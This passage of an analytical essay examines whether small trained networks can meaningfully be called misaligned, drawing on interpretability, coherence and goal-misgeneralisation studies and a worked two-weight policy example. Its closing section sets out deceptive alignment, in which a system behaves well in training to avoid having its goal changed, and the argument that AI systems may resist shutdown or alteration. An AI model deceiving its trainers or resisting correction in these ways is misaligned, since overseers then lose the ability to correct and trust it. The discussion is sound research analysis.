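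Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tested the idea more systematically. For each unit, they looked for a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board that would predict its activity. This worked well for 913 of the 2,048 units in one late layer. They then switched off the units for one pattern that makes a move legal. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases where that pattern made the move legal, and in 0.76% of cases where a different pattern did. So the rules affect the predictions, but in most cases something else keeps the move's probability from falling that far. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* also reports mild evidence against the rule-based account.

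OthelloGPT learned from random games and only predicts which moves are legal, so it has no strategy for winning. Its heuristics still seem to produce a detailed and accurate model of the board. This is relevant to the critics' argument because they often treat "only heuristics" as if it meant "no internal model of anything".

The transformer's design may have pushed it towards learning rules. A commenter on the interim report explains that a transformer can't use its finished representation of the board after one move to work out the board after the next, because it finishes that representation only in its later layers and the next calculation has to start in the earlier ones. The Sokoban network can feed its results back into its first layer. This difference is probably a better explanation than the number of parameters for why the Sokoban network plans and the transformer doesn't, though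 the two tasks are also very different.

Simple heuristics can also combine to produce planning. Each of the Sokoban network's filters follows a very simple local rule, such as "if the path goes right here, continue it one square to the right". The result is planning because the rules work on one another's output before the agent moves. Heuristics and planning can probably coexist in other networks too. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that the chess network Leela represents future moves and that these representations are crucial to its choice in certain positions. It may use simpler rules in the others.

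### Two tiny networks with the same score

Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, considers the question for networks of at most eight elements. Each network controls a simulated creature that moves left and right under falling blocks. The creature has to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. The networks evolved by random mutation over 60,000 generations, and those that did the task better left more offspring.

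Of the experiment's 50 runs, 13 produced networks that never made a mistake. Seven of these networks passed signals only forwards, from the sensors to the motors, and the other six had feedback connections. Albantakis compares one of each kind. Both perform the task perfectly, and "it tries to catch small blocks and avoid large ones" describes both equally well. Everything inside them is also known.

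Albantakis argues that the two networks nevertheless differ in whether the goal could be the network's own. Her argument relies on integrated information theory, which measures how far the parts of a system constrain one another. A system scores zero if cutting it in two loses none of this mutual influence. Any purely feedforward network scores zero, and Albantakis regards it as a cascade of switches that an observer chooses to treat as one thing. In the other network, the two inner elements affect each other, so they form a small unit with its own boundary.

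She doesn't conclude that this second network has goals of its own. She thinks such a unit is necessary for that but far from sufficient, and that goals of this kind would need an enormous number of internal mechanisms, whereas the network has at most three. This argument from size is one of the few that apply directly to very small networks. But it concerns goals that mean something to the system itself, and most researchers claim less than that when they say a maze agent has learned the wrong objective.

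Surprisingly, her criterion would also give a score of zero to any network without feedback connections, including the maze network and a feedforward network a million times larger that could do everything a person can. Albantakis accepts that, in principle, a feedforward network with enough elements could perform any task, but feedback seems to have practical advantages when a task needs memory. On a harder version of the task, with four sizes of block, evolution favoured more integrated networks.

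### What looking inside can settle

Researchers can now test the claim that a particular network only links situations to actions. They can check whether it represents a target, whether it evaluates possible routes before it moves, and whether its actions depend on either. A positive result is strong evidence against the claim if edits to the network also change its behaviour as expected, while a negative result is weaker evidence because the probes may have missed something.

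These studies don't establish which of the properties they found a network must have to count as having an objective. Two people could agree on every fact about the Sokoban network, yet one could say it has an objective because it plans towards an outcome, while the other says it doesn't because nothing in it represents what the outcome is worth. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* compares the two senses of having a goal with two senses of honesty. A person can be honest in that they usually tell the truth, or in that they value telling it. A complete account of someone's brain might reveal whether they value telling the truth, but not which sense of "honest" we should use.

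## Whether coherence increases with capability

Critics who deny objectives to small networks because the networks behave incoherently are often willing to ascribe objectives to large ones. That assumes coherence increases with capability. Researchers have tested this assumption several times since 2023 and got conflicting results, partly because they meant different things by coherence.

### One ranking for many choices

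Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, call a language model's preferences coherent if a single ranking of outcomes can account for them. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 23 models to choose the event they preferred from a pair by answering "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, and pooled the answers.

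They then gave each outcome an average utility and a variance, chosen to match the model's choices as closely as possible. For any two outcomes, let $d$ be the first average minus the second, and let $v$ be the sum of the two variances. The predicted probability that the model chooses the first outcome is

$$\Phi\big(d / \sqrt{v}\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5 each, the model should choose the first about 84% of the time.

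The larger the model, the better its fitted utilities predicted its choices. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. Tossing a coin for each choice would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns are cycles, but the largest models produced one less than 1% of the time. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

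This is good evidence that large models' answers fit a ranking, but it's weaker evidence that small models' preferences are incoherent. Some models answer "A" regardless of the order of the options. GPT-4o did this when choosing between $3,000 and a car, although it consistently preferred $10,000 to the car and the car to $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always answering "A" expresses indifference. In support, they show that the utilities fit much better when they pool the two orders, so that such answers count as a 50–50 split.

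That is convincing for GPT-4o, but a model too weak to compare the options might also answer "A" every time. Pooling the two orders of each pair would put it at 50–50 on every pair, and choices sampled from those probabilities would form a cycle in 25% of sets of three options. The method would therefore misclassify a habit of always answering "A" as disordered preferences.

The method also relies mostly on models' stated preferences, not their behavior. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' utilities resemble one another, and suggest that this is due to overlapping training data. A model could have learned a consistent picture of what people value without trying to bring any of it about. The smallest model they list has 500 million parameters, nearly 400 times as many as the Sokoban planner, so the results don't cover low-capability networks.

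### Sixty entities ranked by people

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed the opposite, a "hot mess theory" that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. Fourteen volunteers who had or were working towards a PhD helped to test it. Some of them listed 60 machine-learning models, organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence. Those ranking coherence were asked to judge how well a single fixed utility function could explain each entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoided undermining itself.

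In what Sohl-Dickstein calls a pilot experiment, entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. This held among living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence. The coherence ranking may also reflect how well people understand an entity. Crows might be as coherent as sea anemones, but do more things that people can't interpret.

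The survey's instructions also combine different properties. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique of a later study, points out that someone can have many unrelated goals without undermining any of them. A thermostat comes closer than Google to having one simple goal, but that is little evidence of which one coordinates its parts better. Still, the survey is a problem for critics of ascribing objectives to small networks, because its raters did not find simple systems especially incoherent.

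### Systematic and random errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced impressions with repeated trials. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the variance divided by the error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and close to 1 if its mistakes are almost entirely random.

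The measure behaves oddly on coding tasks, where a program either passes a test or fails it. If the model's programs pass a certain test in a share $p$ of runs, the error is $1-p$, the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$. Error-incoherence is therefore

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{1-p} = p$$

which is simply the pass rate. A model that passes in 3 of 30 runs scores 0.1, and one that passes in 27 of 30 scores 0.9. Over many tests, the score is an average of the pass rates that gives more weight to the tests the model fails more often.

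Generally, the longer models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. Size had a less consistent effect. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 language models of up to 32 billion parameters on general-knowledge questions. On easy questions, the larger models' errors were less incoherent. On the hardest ones, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, a trend the researchers call noisy.

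Hägele and colleagues also trained transformers with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, a range that includes the maze and Sokoban networks. Each learned to copy a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function in four dimensions. The researchers then let each network follow its own predictions for 2,048 steps from 4,096 starting points. Larger networks finished closer to the lowest point, but bias fell faster than variance with size, so a larger share of their remaining error was random. The researchers take this to suggest that networks learn the right objective before they can pursue it reliably.

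By this measure, the smallest networks were the most coherent, the reverse of what critics of small networks assume. This does not show that they were pursuing some other point. *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that bias can come from a lack of ability, and that a rock, or a broken model that always gives the same answer, would count as extremely coherent. One commenter replied that the treatment of rocks hardly matters because the “Hot Mess” paper is about highly capable systems, but it matters a lot for low-capability networks. An agent that runs past the coin on every attempt and one that gets stuck against the same wall on every attempt would both score as coherent, but only the first is plausibly pursuing the wrong objective.

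One of the researchers accepted that the word "coherence" had confused readers and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence".

| Study | What counts as coherent | Change with capability or size |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | One ranking of outcomes predicts the model's choices | Rose |
| Sohl-Dickstein | People judge that the behaviour serves consistent goals | Fell |
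| Hägele and colleagues | Errors are the same from one run to the next | Rose on easy questions, stayed level or fell on the hardest, and fell in the small transformers |

These results can all be true, because a large model could rank 500 outcomes consistently, strike people as having no clear purpose, and make a different mistake each time it attempts a hard problem.

### Inability or lack of a goal

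A system's capability affects all three measures. An agent that never reaches the cheese may not be seeking it, or may be seeking it but unable to find the way. Weak networks fail more often, so they tend to look less goal-directed even if they pursue their goals just as consistently as strong ones.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* expresses its comparison between what a model does and what it could do as a fraction:

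$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual} - \text{random}}{\text{best with its abilities} - \text{random}}$$

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement has a typical error of 10%, so the model should measure each block several times. With four blocks to choose from, random choices give an average tower of 15 cm and perfect choices give 17 cm. If a model measures well enough to average 16.6 cm but actually averages 15.8 cm, it gains 0.8 cm over random choice out of a possible 1.6 cm, so its goal-directedness is 0.5. A model that also averages 15.8 cm, but measures too poorly to do better, would score 1.

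The researchers estimated each model's measuring ability with a separate task in which it only had to report a block's height. They used its errors on that task to simulate the towers it could have built. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025. Most scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only part of the task. Prompts that encouraged them to try harder helped only somewhat. A model's scores were fairly consistent across tasks and differed from its raw performance, which suggests that the method measures something other than capability.

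It may not control for capability completely, because combining several subtasks is itself a skill, and a model that lacks that skill would appear unmotivated. The researchers also excluded runs that a model failed to finish in a reasonable number of steps. Most of these runs came from smaller models, so excluding them could have made those models look better than they were.

When researchers hid the opponent's paddle in Pong, the network's score fell to the level of random play, so the formula's numerator is zero. If the network could still have returned the ball, its goal-directedness is zero. If it had never learned to position its paddle without seeing the opponent's, the denominator is also zero and the fraction is undefined, so the failure gives no information about whether the network was trying to win.

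Researchers would have to measure the network's ability separately to decide between these possibilities. They can ask a language model to measure a block, but the Pong network takes no instructions. They could retrain the Pong network briefly and see how quickly it recovers, much as Shah and colleagues propose for goal misgeneralisation, although retraining can add an ability as well as reveal one.

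### A stronger agent and a useless key

Greater capability does not guarantee that an agent will pursue only its assigned goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B on grids written as text, where it had to reach a goal square one move at a time. The model chose worse moves on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. This is what one would expect of an agent that seeks the goal but has limited skill.

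When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. After the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them. About 97% of its moves were optimal. Of the rest, 75% went towards the key, though perhaps half would have done so by chance on an open grid. The key therefore had a real but modest effect on the model's moves.

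The researchers also built grids with two equally short routes and put a useless key on one route. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it. With only about 100 pairs of runs, this difference could be due to chance.

The small keys-and-chests agent also went after keys it didn't need. GPT-OSS-20B, which has thousands of times as many parameters as a typical small game-playing network, showed a milder form of the same behaviour. If an attraction to useless keys meant that an agent had heuristics rather than an objective, it would be evidence against the larger model having an objective too. It is more natural to say that the larger model pursues the goal square and is sometimes distracted.

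Probes on the model's activations recovered a rough map of the grid, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. Some of its mistakes may therefore have come from errors in the map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Behaviour alone would not have distinguished these explanations.

### Breadth of training

Larger models have often had more varied training as well, so an apparent effect of size may be an effect of variety. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Variety may be one reason. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when training favours reasoning about reward over behaviour that earns reward without it. It hypothesises that more varied training makes such reasoning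 more likely.

Suppose training consists of 1,000 rounds spread evenly over 10 games. A trick that works in only one game can earn reward in at most 100 rounds, while a strategy that works in every game can earn it in all 1,000. If the same rounds are spread over 100 games, the trick's maximum drops to 10 rounds and the general strategy's stays at 1,000.

In the toy model from *Physics of RL*, reasoning about reward can be very rare at the start and still become dominant if training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability requires multiplying the variety of training by about the same factor.

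This resembles the argument by Hubinger and colleagues that search becomes worthwhile when an environment contains many different situations. Neither argument requires a large network. The Sokoban planner learned only one game, but that game's levels required many different solutions. Langosco and colleagues' maze agents also got better at finding the cheese when its position varied more in training, though the network's design stayed the same.

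These cases suggest that variety can matter at a fixed size, but they don't show that it matters more than size. The maze result is about which objective an agent pursues, not how coherently it pursues it, and the Sokoban network had an unusual design that gave it extra computation before each move. A direct comparison would train small and large networks of the same design on narrow and on varied sets of levels, then test all of them on new levels they were able to solve.

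## When a small network can be called misaligned

Measures of coherence describe how a network behaves. To call the network misaligned, we also need a standard and some property of the network that can meet or fail it. People use the word "misaligned" for at least three different comparisons.

| Reading | What they compare with the designers' wishes | What the network must have |
|---|---|---|
| Failed purpose | What the network does | A job that someone gave it |
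| Wrong behavioural objective | The objective that best explains what it does | Behaviour that an objective helps to predict |
| Wrong internal objective | The objective it represents and uses to select actions | Such a representation |

### Which reading the charge defeats

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with AI coding agents, uses the first reading. It counts a breakdown as misalignment if the developer had to correct the agent for not following an instruction or for misjudging what the developer meant. The standard comes entirely from the wishes the developer expressed, so the agent doesn't need an objective of its own. A small network can be misaligned in this sense, and so can an alarm clock that rings at the wrong hour. The category-error charge doesn't apply to this reading, but the reading is very broad, since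 it covers a network that fails because it has hardly been trained.

The second reading is narrower because it excludes failures caused by a lack of ability. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) uses a similar definition for Codex, a language model that writes code. The paper calls a model misaligned if it outputs B when the user would prefer A, provided that the model can do A and can tell when the user wants A and when the user wants B. The paper also notes that it is unclear how far such models have "intent".

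The researchers placed three worked examples before each programming problem. Codex wrote worse code after examples with subtle bugs than after correct ones, and an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. The better results after correct examples are good evidence that Codex could write better code. The evidence for the other condition is weaker, because the researchers assumed without testing that a little extra training would teach Codex to detect the instruction.

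The category-error charge also fails against the second reading, because a behavioural objective describes only a network's behaviour, not the mechanism behind it. Critics can still object that the description is useless for a particular network.

The charge succeeds against the third reading for any network without an internal objective. If the Pong network only keeps its paddle level with the other one, it has no internal objective to compare with the designers' wishes. Strictly, the fault is a failed presupposition, because calling the network misaligned in this sense assumes that it has such an objective. But someone has to show that the network lacks one, which would be hard for the Sokoban planner.

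Some definitions don't fit neatly under any one reading. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) define misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. If a system running a power grid overloads a line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance, they call that a mistake. They use "know" very broadly, including cases where a model has learned an "instinctive" bias, so although the definition sounds like a claim about the system's internals, a system might meet it without representing any goal. They are writing about severe harm from very capable AI, and the definition would be awkward to apply to a maze agent.

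### A policy with two weights

A very small example shows how the readings come apart. An agent stands in the middle of a level and goes left or right. One input, $c$, is +1 if the coin is on the right and −1 if it is on the left. The other, $r$, gives the side of the level's end in the same way, but reaches the policy multiplied by a fixed positive number $a$, much as one object in a picture can be brighter than another. The policy has two weights and goes right with probability

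$$\sigma(w_c\,c + w_r\,a\,r), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

In training, the coin is always on the same side as the end, so $c = r$, and the correct move is towards the coin. The margin, or score in favour of the correct side, is $m = w_c + a\,w_r$, and the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$. Each step of gradient descent changes $w_c$ and $w_r$ in the ratio 1 to $a$, because changing $w_r$ affects the margin $a$ times as much as changing $w_c$ by the same amount. If the weights start at zero, $(w_c, w_r)$ is therefore always $k(1, a)$, where $k$ grows during training, and the margin is $k(1+a^2)$. If training stops when the margin reaches 10, the loss is about 0.000045, whatever $a$ is.

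Now put the coin on one side and the end on the other. The score in favour of the coin is

$$k(1 - a^2) = 10 \cdot \frac{1-a^2}{1+a^2}$$

| $a$ | Weights $(w_c, w_r)$ | Pull of the coin | Pull of the end | What the policy does when they are on opposite sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (2, 4) | 2 | 8 | Goes to the end with probability 0.9975 |
| 1 | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | Goes either way with probability 0.5 |
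| 0.5 | (8, 4) | 8 | 2 | Goes to the coin with probability 0.9975 |

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this situation *goal-environment ambiguity*. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both throughout training. The paper proves that training in such an environment may result in goal misgeneralisation. Here the scale of one input determines whether misgeneralisation occurs, and few people would consider that scale part of the agent's goal.

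On the first reading, the policy with $a = 2$ fails its purpose on nearly every level that separates the coin from the end, the one with $a = 1$ fails on half of them, and the one with $a = 0.5$ hardly ever fails. On the second reading, the policy with $a = 2$ has the wrong behavioural objective and the one with $a = 0.5$ has the right one, but the one with $a = 1$ has no preferred target to compare with the coin. Saying that it aims to reach either the coin or the end would not help us predict its moves, because every move on these levels leads to one of them. On the third reading, none of the policies is misaligned, because none of them represents what will happen after its move.

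The test for Codex gives yet another result, in which the first policy counts as misaligned. Two steps of gradient descent on levels that separate the targets, with a step size of 1, raise the policy's probability of going to the coin from 0.0025 to 0.93, and it still makes the correct move 99% of the time on the original levels. This is reasonable evidence that the policy was capable of the right choice, and its inputs already showed which side the coin was on. The policy with $a = 1$ meets the same criteria whenever it happens to choose the end, so a policy can count as misaligned under this test even if it has no preferred target.

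The word "objective" adds very little to the weights here. With $a = 2$, the policy will go to the coin with probability 0.88 if the end is missing and $r$ is 0. We can predict this from the two weights but not from the description "it is trying to reach the end", which is no shorter. The pragmatic objection therefore holds in this case, partly because anyone can easily read the whole policy, and partly because each level consists of one move, so the policy can't reach the same target by different routes. Neither reason applies to the agent that found its way to the corner of unfamiliar mazes.

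### Functions that come from training

A network's history could also provide a standard for what counts as an error. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) starts from a common view in the philosophy of biology that a part's function is whatever natural selection preserved it for doing. On this view, a heart that stops pumping is malfunctioning, though nobody thinks hearts have goals.

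Something can persist because of its effects without having a function. For example, a leaking gas hose might stay unrepaired because its fumes kill everyone who comes to fix it. Butlin therefore follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in ascribing functions only where the persistence results from particular processes, including natural selection and learning from feedback. Training preserves combinations of weights that have the right effects and alters the others, so a trained network has functions, which it can perform well or badly.

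Butlin thinks a network can have a function without having a goal. AlexNet, an image classifier, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories by comparing its answers with the correct labels. It has the function of classifying pictures but no goal, because its answer to one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next. When a network learns an Atari game by reinforcement learning, its moves do affect what it sees next, and training gives an early move credit for points that come later. Butlin says such a network has a goal, because we can explain some of its moves by what they contribute to reward over a whole episode. On this view, the network doesn't have to reason before each move, and it keeps the goal after training ends because its history still explains what it does. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, generally deny that a policy with frozen parameters is an agent.

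This is a good answer to critics who think a network without planning can't be held to any standard. It is less helpful for deciding whether a network's objective is misaligned, for three reasons.

Butlin accepts that a network trained to copy the Atari player from labelled examples would have no goal, even if it behaved identically. The copy would make the same moves in new situations, so knowing which network has the goal wouldn't help predict what either will do.

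Second, a network's training history can leave its function undecided. The two-weight policy learns from correct answers and its one move ends the level, so in Butlin's terms it has a function but no goal. Its function could be to go to the side with the coin or to the side with the end of the level, because every training example supported both. The CoinRun agent's history is a little more informative, since only touching the coin produced a reward.

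Third, on Butlin's account, a reinforcement-trained network's goal seems to be reward itself. The agent that ran past the coin would then have had the goal its training gave it and failed to achieve it. The account explains how the agent can be in error but doesn't give it a second, wrong objective, so it supports the first reading better than the other two. Butlin says he isn't trying to describe goal-directed behaviour in the sense that psychologists contrast with habit.

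### Systems that maintain themselves

Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, base standards on how a living system keeps itself going now, rather than on its history. The heart's function is to pump blood because the rest of the body depends on it, and the heart depends on the rest of the body. They think behaviour works in a similar way, since using a habit strengthens it and a person's or animal's many habits support one another. They think a single habit isn't enough to set a standard, and they compare it to a parasite.

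They set three requirements for behaviour that has a purpose of its own:

1. The behaviour begins in relation to a goal.
2. The agent can compensate for disturbances or switch to another method.
3. The outcome matters to what the agent does next. After success it moves on to something else, and after failure it tries again in a way that takes account of the failure, or gives up and turns to another of its goals.

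A robot that stops when it finishes a task may fail the third requirement, because it may simply have reached the end of its instructions.

Their main example is a mistake that infants make at about 8 to 12 months. An adult hides a toy at place A several times, and the infant finds it each time. Then the adult hides it at place B while the infant watches. A few seconds later, the infant reaches for A again. Barandiaran and Rama explain this as a conflict between the habit of reaching for A and the goal of getting the toy. The infant has made a mistake by its own standards. Two signs of this are that infants look at the people around them more after searching in the wrong place, and that they usually search in the right place after several more trials.

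The agent in the first maze experiment made a similar mistake when it went to the corner where the cheese had always been. It met the second requirement fairly well, since it found new routes to the corner. But its weights didn't change when it found no cheese there, so it would make the same choice in the same maze next time. Under Barandiaran and Rama's third requirement, the maze agent, unlike the infant, therefore has no purpose of its own.

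This is a better basis for a category-error charge than the complaint that small networks have only heuristics, because a system that must maintain itself differs in kind from one that need not. But the argument applies regardless of size, so it would also exclude a frozen network with a trillion parameters. It doesn't affect the first two readings either, since they take their standard from the designers. Barandiaran and Rama themselves say that designers and users assign purposes to artefacts, and that one may call artefacts goal-directed towards those externally defined ends.

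They also warn against equating a system's goal with the state it ends up in. By that definition, no system could ever fail, and the main goal of every living thing would be to die. Similarly, a network could never fail at its behavioural objective if we defined that objective as whatever the network does. We have to infer the objective from some of the behaviour and then test it on the rest.

### Shortcut, robustness failure or malfunction

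Critics often suggest that another word would describe the failure better. The alternatives lead us to expect different things.

| Label | What we should expect when the coin and the end separate | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong behavioural objective | The agent reaches the end, by new routes if necessary | It stops progressing when the usual route closes |
| Shortcut | The agent follows the feature that went with success in training | Changing that feature makes no difference |
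| Robustness failure | The agent does worse, in no particular direction | It reliably reaches one wrong target |
| Malfunction | Some part no longer works as it did in training | Every part works as before |

"Shortcut" is often the most informative alternative, because researchers partly understand why networks learn shortcuts. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied a model similar to the two-weight policy, but with unambiguous training data. One input always matched the right answer. A second input, ten times as large, matched it in 90% of the training examples, and 298 more inputs contained only noise. The model classified all 1,000 training examples correctly, with a loss of about a billionth. On test data where the large input was right only 10% of the time, the model's accuracy fell below 40%, worse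 than guessing.

They argue that gradient descent favours the smallest weights that give every training example at least a certain margin, even if some examples end up with much larger margins than others. The large input needs only a small weight to have a strong effect. The model then gets the remaining 10% of examples right by fitting their noise, which doesn't help with new examples. They propose a loss that pushes all the margins towards the same value, which reduced reliance on shortcuts in several image and language tasks. It wouldn't help the two-weight policy, whose training margins are all 10 already. That policy would have to be trained on levels where the coin and the end are on different sides.

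Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, add a second cause. In their analysis of linear networks, a feature shared by many training examples is learned faster and also has more influence once training is over. In a simple case, a feature shared by a fraction $\pi$ of the examples ends up with a weight of

$$\frac{\pi}{s + \pi}$$

where $s$ measures how widely the examples scatter. If $s$ is 0.5, a feature in 90% of the examples gets a weight of 0.64 and one in 10% gets 0.17. With no scatter, both would get 1. The imbalance can remain even when training controls the margins, so the explanation that Puli and colleagues give is probably incomplete.

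These results help predict which feature a network will follow, but not whether it will find a new route to that feature. A behavioural objective can still be useful for predicting that.

"Robustness failure" describes a network that fails because an unfamiliar situation has confused it. The Codex researchers thought confusion from the buggy examples was unlikely to be a large factor, because the model's training data contained plenty of poor code. The gap between what Codex wrote and what it could write also increased with model size, although a more capable model would normally be harder to confuse. In the two-weight example, guessing would reach the coin on half of the separated levels. The policy with $a = 2$ reaches it on 0.25% of them, which is far too consistent to be confusion. The label fits the policy with $a = 1$ much better.

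Researchers can check for a robustness failure directly. The misgeneralising agents in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* scored well on the proxy goal and performed well on levels where the proxy and true goals agreed, so incompetence does not explain their failures.

"Malfunction" is the least helpful label for these cases, because the policy with $a = 2$ applies the same weights before and after the coin moves. Similarly, a frog that snaps at a pellet that looks like a fly has nothing wrong with its tongue. "Malfunction" would suit a network whose stored weights had been corrupted.

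The label also affects what engineers should do. Ngo and colleagues imagine an agent that plans, as PlaNet does, with separate learned models of the world and of reward. A better world model should help if the agent fails because it predicts the world badly, but it could make things worse if the reward model is wrong, because the agent would pursue the wrong outcome more competently. In small networks without these separate parts, engineers can't choose which model to repair, and they usually have to decide which levels to add to training.

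### What a behavioural objective lets us infer

If a behavioural objective has survived tests in changed environments, it is reasonable to use it to predict where the network will go in similar ones. Brown and Young gave such predictions a broad basis by testing each of their agents in over 250 changed environments. It is also reasonable to expect the network to use its skills while heading to the wrong place, as the CoinRun agent did when it jumped over obstacles and ran past the coin. Langosco and colleagues argue that this can make goal misgeneralisation more dangerous than incompetence, because a competent agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent one causes accidents. How bad those states can be depends on what the agent can affect, and a maze agent can affect very little.

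A behavioural objective doesn't imply planning. The two-weight policy with $a = 2$ reliably goes to the end of the level but can't plan.

It doesn't imply deception either. The kind that worries safety researchers most is *deceptive alignment*, in which a system behaves well during training as a means to some other end. Ngo and colleagues' account of it requires the following:

1. The system has a goal that extends beyond the present task.
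2. It can use knowledge about itself and its training when it chooses actions.
3. It predicts that good behaviour now will make people more likely to deploy it, and training less likely to change its goal.
4. It behaves well for that reason, and stops when it detects that behaving well no longer serves its goal.

A system that prefers an action its trainers don't reward illustrates the first requirement. If the system considers only the immediate result, it takes the action, and training changes the system. Only a system that looks far enough ahead has a reason not to take the action.

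The CoinRun agent did what its designers wanted in training and something else afterwards, as a deceptive agent might. The much simpler explanation is that going to the end of the level and getting the coin required the same moves in training, so the agent could behave well there without deceiving anyone. Good behaviour followed by bad behaviour is therefore not enough to show deception.

A system also needs more than an objective to resist correction. The usual argument is that being shut down or altered would interfere with almost any goal. Ngo and colleagues sum this up with a line from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". A system can act on this only if it can represent the possibility of being shut down or altered, predict how that would affect its goal, and act to prevent it. The two-weight policy changed its preference after two steps of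 further training and had no means of preventing this. Some maze agents kept going to the corner despite occasional training levels with the cheese elsewhere, because those levels were too rare to change them much.

Even an internal objective wouldn't be enough to call a small network misaligned. The Sokoban network plans many moves ahead, and its plans are about boxes, walls and targets. Its inputs contain nothing about the people who train it or the computer it runs on, so it can't take them into account in its plans.
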